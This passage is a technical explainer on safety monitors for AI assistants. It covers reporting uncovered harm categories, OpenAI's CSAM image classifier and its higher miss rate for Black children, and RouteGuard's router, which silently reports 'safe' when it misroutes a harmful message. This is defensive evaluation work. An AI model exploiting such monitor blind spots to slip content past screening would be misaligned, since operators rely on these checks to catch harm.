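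A report should give each average with the number of categories it covers and the number it leaves out, such as "83% recall on the four categories with a detector; no detector for the other four". The repair changes only the scores for single messages, so recall for the fraud category is still 0%.

On the dashboard, the fraud row should show a grey "no detector" instead of the green "no incidents". Coop, a free tool for reviewing flagged content, also makes missing information visible. Its developer explains in ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) that Coop has fields for every outside classifier's documentation and leaves them empty when the maker has published none. An empty field encourages users to ask the maker about it.

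### Passing, blocking or reviewing unmeasured content

The example monitor has no detector for four categories, so every message is partly unmeasured. A rule that blocked unmeasured content would therefore block every message. Sending every message to reviewers is also impractical. At 30 seconds each, 100,000 messages a day would take 833 hours to review, the work of more than 100 full-time reviewers.

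For a permanent gap, the team usually has to let messages pass and openly accept the risk, or switch off the feature that creates the gap. For example, it could refuse picture uploads until it has an image classifier. It can also send reviewers a random sample of messages. If one message in a thousand involves fraud, reviewing 200 a day would find about six cases a month, enough to show that the problem exists.

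Failed calls are different because they are rare and often temporary. The adapter can retry, hold the message for a few seconds, and then either send it to a person or block it, depending on the harm. A public post can wait for review more easily than a message from someone in distress, who may need a reply with a crisis line immediately.

Some coverage gaps are temporary. When a chatbot displays its answer as it is generated, OpenAI's moderation scores arrive only after the full answer is available, and the user may have already read it. A team that wants to screen answers before anyone sees them has to give up the live display or use a different check for the unfinished text.

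### Adding a detector or dropping the claim

Adding a second classifier is often the quickest way to fill a gap. OpenAI's free service covers self-harm, so the example monitor could use it for that category alone. The suicide message would then get a real score. The mapping would need a new row, and the adapter would have to mark self-harm as not measured whenever the second service fails.

The same service would be a poor choice for fraud, because it caught few of the harmful financial items in Kang and colleagues' benchmark. The team might do better to fine-tune a guard model on fraud messages from its own users. Fine-tuning lets the team define fraud for itself, but it requires labelled examples. The team must then retest the old categories, because training on a new harm can damage detection of the others.

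Dropping the claim that the monitor covers a category takes almost no work. The company can keep medical advice in its safety taxonomy, as something the assistant should not give, and remove it from the list of harms that the monitor detects. This doesn't give users extra protection, but the people responsible for the assistant will know that they need another safeguard, such as stricter training of the assistant itself. That is better than listing a fraud or medical detector on a dashboard when no such detector exists.

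### OpenAI's classifier for child abuse images

OpenAI's general service checks text, but not images, for sexual content involving minors, and the company's *CSAM guidance* warns that the service "isn't a substitute for dedicated CSAM detection". In November 2026, OpenAI released a separate image classifier, free to approved organisations. According to ROOST, to be approved, an organisation must have a way to review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US organisation that receives such reports.

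The two classifiers also have separate software interfaces, and OpenAI defines a different result type for each. A developer can request general moderation scores together with a generated answer, but the CSAM classifier needs its own request. A team that requests only the general scores therefore has no CSAM check on its images, and its records should mark that check as not measured.

Neither classifier replaces hash matching, which compares an image with digital fingerprints of known abuse material. Hash matching can recognise a known picture after someone resizes it, but it can't recognise a new one, so "no match" means only that the image isn't on the list of known material. The new classifier covers unfamiliar images by estimating whether they contain abuse.

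OpenAI compared the classifier with its existing tool on user-uploaded images. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports the company's estimate that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. If the existing tool flagged 100 images, 20 of them abusive, the classifier would flag 52 with the same 20, and the share of correct flags would rise from 20% to 38%. Reviewers would have much less work, but the classifier would still miss about as many abusive images as the existing tool.

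Results from early users are harder to interpret. Reviewers at one company, fal, confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material, which measures precision but not how much the classifier missed. SafetyKit did measure misses, but only for drawings and animations, where it found that the classifier detected 90% of cases.

A specialised tool can have gaps of its own. In *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out that, in OpenAI's published results, the classifier's main signal flagged about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other reported racial groups. The miss rate for Black children was therefore 2.5 to 4 times as high. ROOST adds that detection is weaker for the youngest children and that OpenAI has not tested the classifier on video.

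Rodriguez and colleagues praise OpenAI for publishing these figures. They point out that the makers of rival classifiers publish no comparable documentation, so nobody can tell whether those classifiers do better. At least one of the writers works with ROOST, which helped launch the classifier, so the praise is not entirely independent. But the disparity comes from OpenAI's own tests, and a team could act on it by lowering the threshold and paying for more human review, since a threshold that looks adequate on average leaves some children much less protected.

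### RouteGuard and its "no expert needed" route

A team that adds a classifier for every gap needs some way to decide which ones to run. Mo and colleagues, who built the GuardZoo benchmark, proposed one in May 2026. Their system, RouteGuard, has a router that reads each conversation and sends it to one or more of five small expert models:

| Expert | Harms |
|---|---|
| Agent | Unsafe actions by AI agents |
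| Cyber | Cyberattacks, copyright violations, sensitive information |
| Harm | Physical harm, weapons and drugs, self-harm, mental health crises, abuse of children or animals |
| Non-violent | Non-violent unethical behaviour |
| Social | Hate and harassment, politics, misinformation, sexual content |

Each expert lists the violations it finds in its own field, and RouteGuard combines the lists. On GuardZoo, the largest version scored a macro F1 of 70.99% across the 15 categories, against 70.54% for the best single model that Mo and colleagues fine-tuned on the same data. They call the gains modest, and a team that already has a well-trained single model would have little reason to switch for half a point. RouteGuard's advantage was larger on the two datasets kept out of training, where its micro average was 53.1%, against 46.4% for the best single model.

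The experts did much better individually than the system's overall results might suggest. In its own field, the small agent expert scored 94.4%, compared with 80.6% for a single model of the same size. Some of that advantage seems to be lost in routing. With the same five experts, replacing the smallest router with a medium-sized one raised macro F1 from 67.8% to 70.2%.

The router can also decide that a conversation needs no expert, and RouteGuard then reports "safe". This saves time on harmless messages, but RouteGuard also reports "safe" when the router fails to recognise a harmful one. Choosing the wrong expert can have the same result, because Mo and colleagues trained each expert to return nothing for harms outside its field. If the router sends a phishing request only to the social expert, that expert correctly returns nothing and the system reports "safe".

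If the router picks the right expert for 90% of fraud messages and that expert catches 95% of what it receives, recall is

$$0.90 \times 0.95 = 85.5\%$$

Testing the expert alone would miss the harmful messages that the router fails to send it. The log should record which experts ran and mark the other categories as "screened by router only". The team can then take a random sample of the messages that reached no expert, run all five experts on it, and count the harmful messages the router missed.

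RouteGuard is useful for closing gaps mainly because a team can add an expert without retraining the others. Mo and colleagues introduced the five fields one at a time, training a new expert for each and updating the router on 20% of the data from all fields. RouteGuard's category scores held up better than those of single models that they fine-tuned on each new field in turn. The description suggests that this fine-tuning included no examples from earlier fields, while the router's training did, which would give RouteGuard some advantage in the comparison. They acknowledge that the method depends on keeping some of the earlier data.

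If a team installs a fraud expert but forgets to update the router, the system will never use the expert. Every fraud message will go to another expert or to none, and the log will show a fraud category that has a detector but no flags. The support record would look complete, so the team could find the mistake only by sending test messages through the whole system.

### What extra detectors cost

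Each new detector adds false alarms. If eight detectors each wrongly flag 1% of harmless messages, and their errors are independent, the share that at least one of them flags is

$$1 - 0.99^8 \approx 7.7\%$$

Suppose eight detectors each wrongly flag 1% of harmless messages, and a message is flagged if any of them flags it. If their errors are independent, 100,000 harmless messages produce about 7,700 false alarms, compared with 1,000 for a single detector. The combined rate would stay at 1% if the detectors all made the same mistakes, and would reach 8% if their mistakes never overlapped. To keep it at 1% with independent errors, each detector could wrongly flag only about 0.13% of harmless messages, which usually means a higher threshold and lower recall.

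Delays add up in a similar way. Eight detectors that each take 0.1 seconds need 0.8 seconds if they run one after another. Running them at the same time is faster, but it still uses eight times the computing power of one detector, and the monitor has to wait for the slowest. If each detector has a 1% chance of taking more than a second, about 7.7% of messages will wait that long, assuming the delays are independent. A router avoids much of this delay and computation by running only a few experts, but it introduces the silent "safe" verdicts described above.

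Labelling can cost more than computing. Labelling the 12,327 GuardZoo conversations that went to human annotators would take about 410 hours at two minutes each, not counting any training or quality checks. Mo and colleagues relied on a professional team with a core of 20 to 30 annotators. A company that needs 145 harmful messages for each of eight categories has much less to label, but it has to repeat the work for each language and find people who can judge medical advice as well as insults.

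The team also has to repeat this work when the system changes, because a new model version can alter the scores and a new schema category starts without a detector. They can block the software from starting if any category lacks an entry in the support record, and rerun the test messages after every change to a model, mapping or threshold. Each entry should include the model version and the date of the last test. Any entry that relies on Perspective API will be wrong once the service closes.
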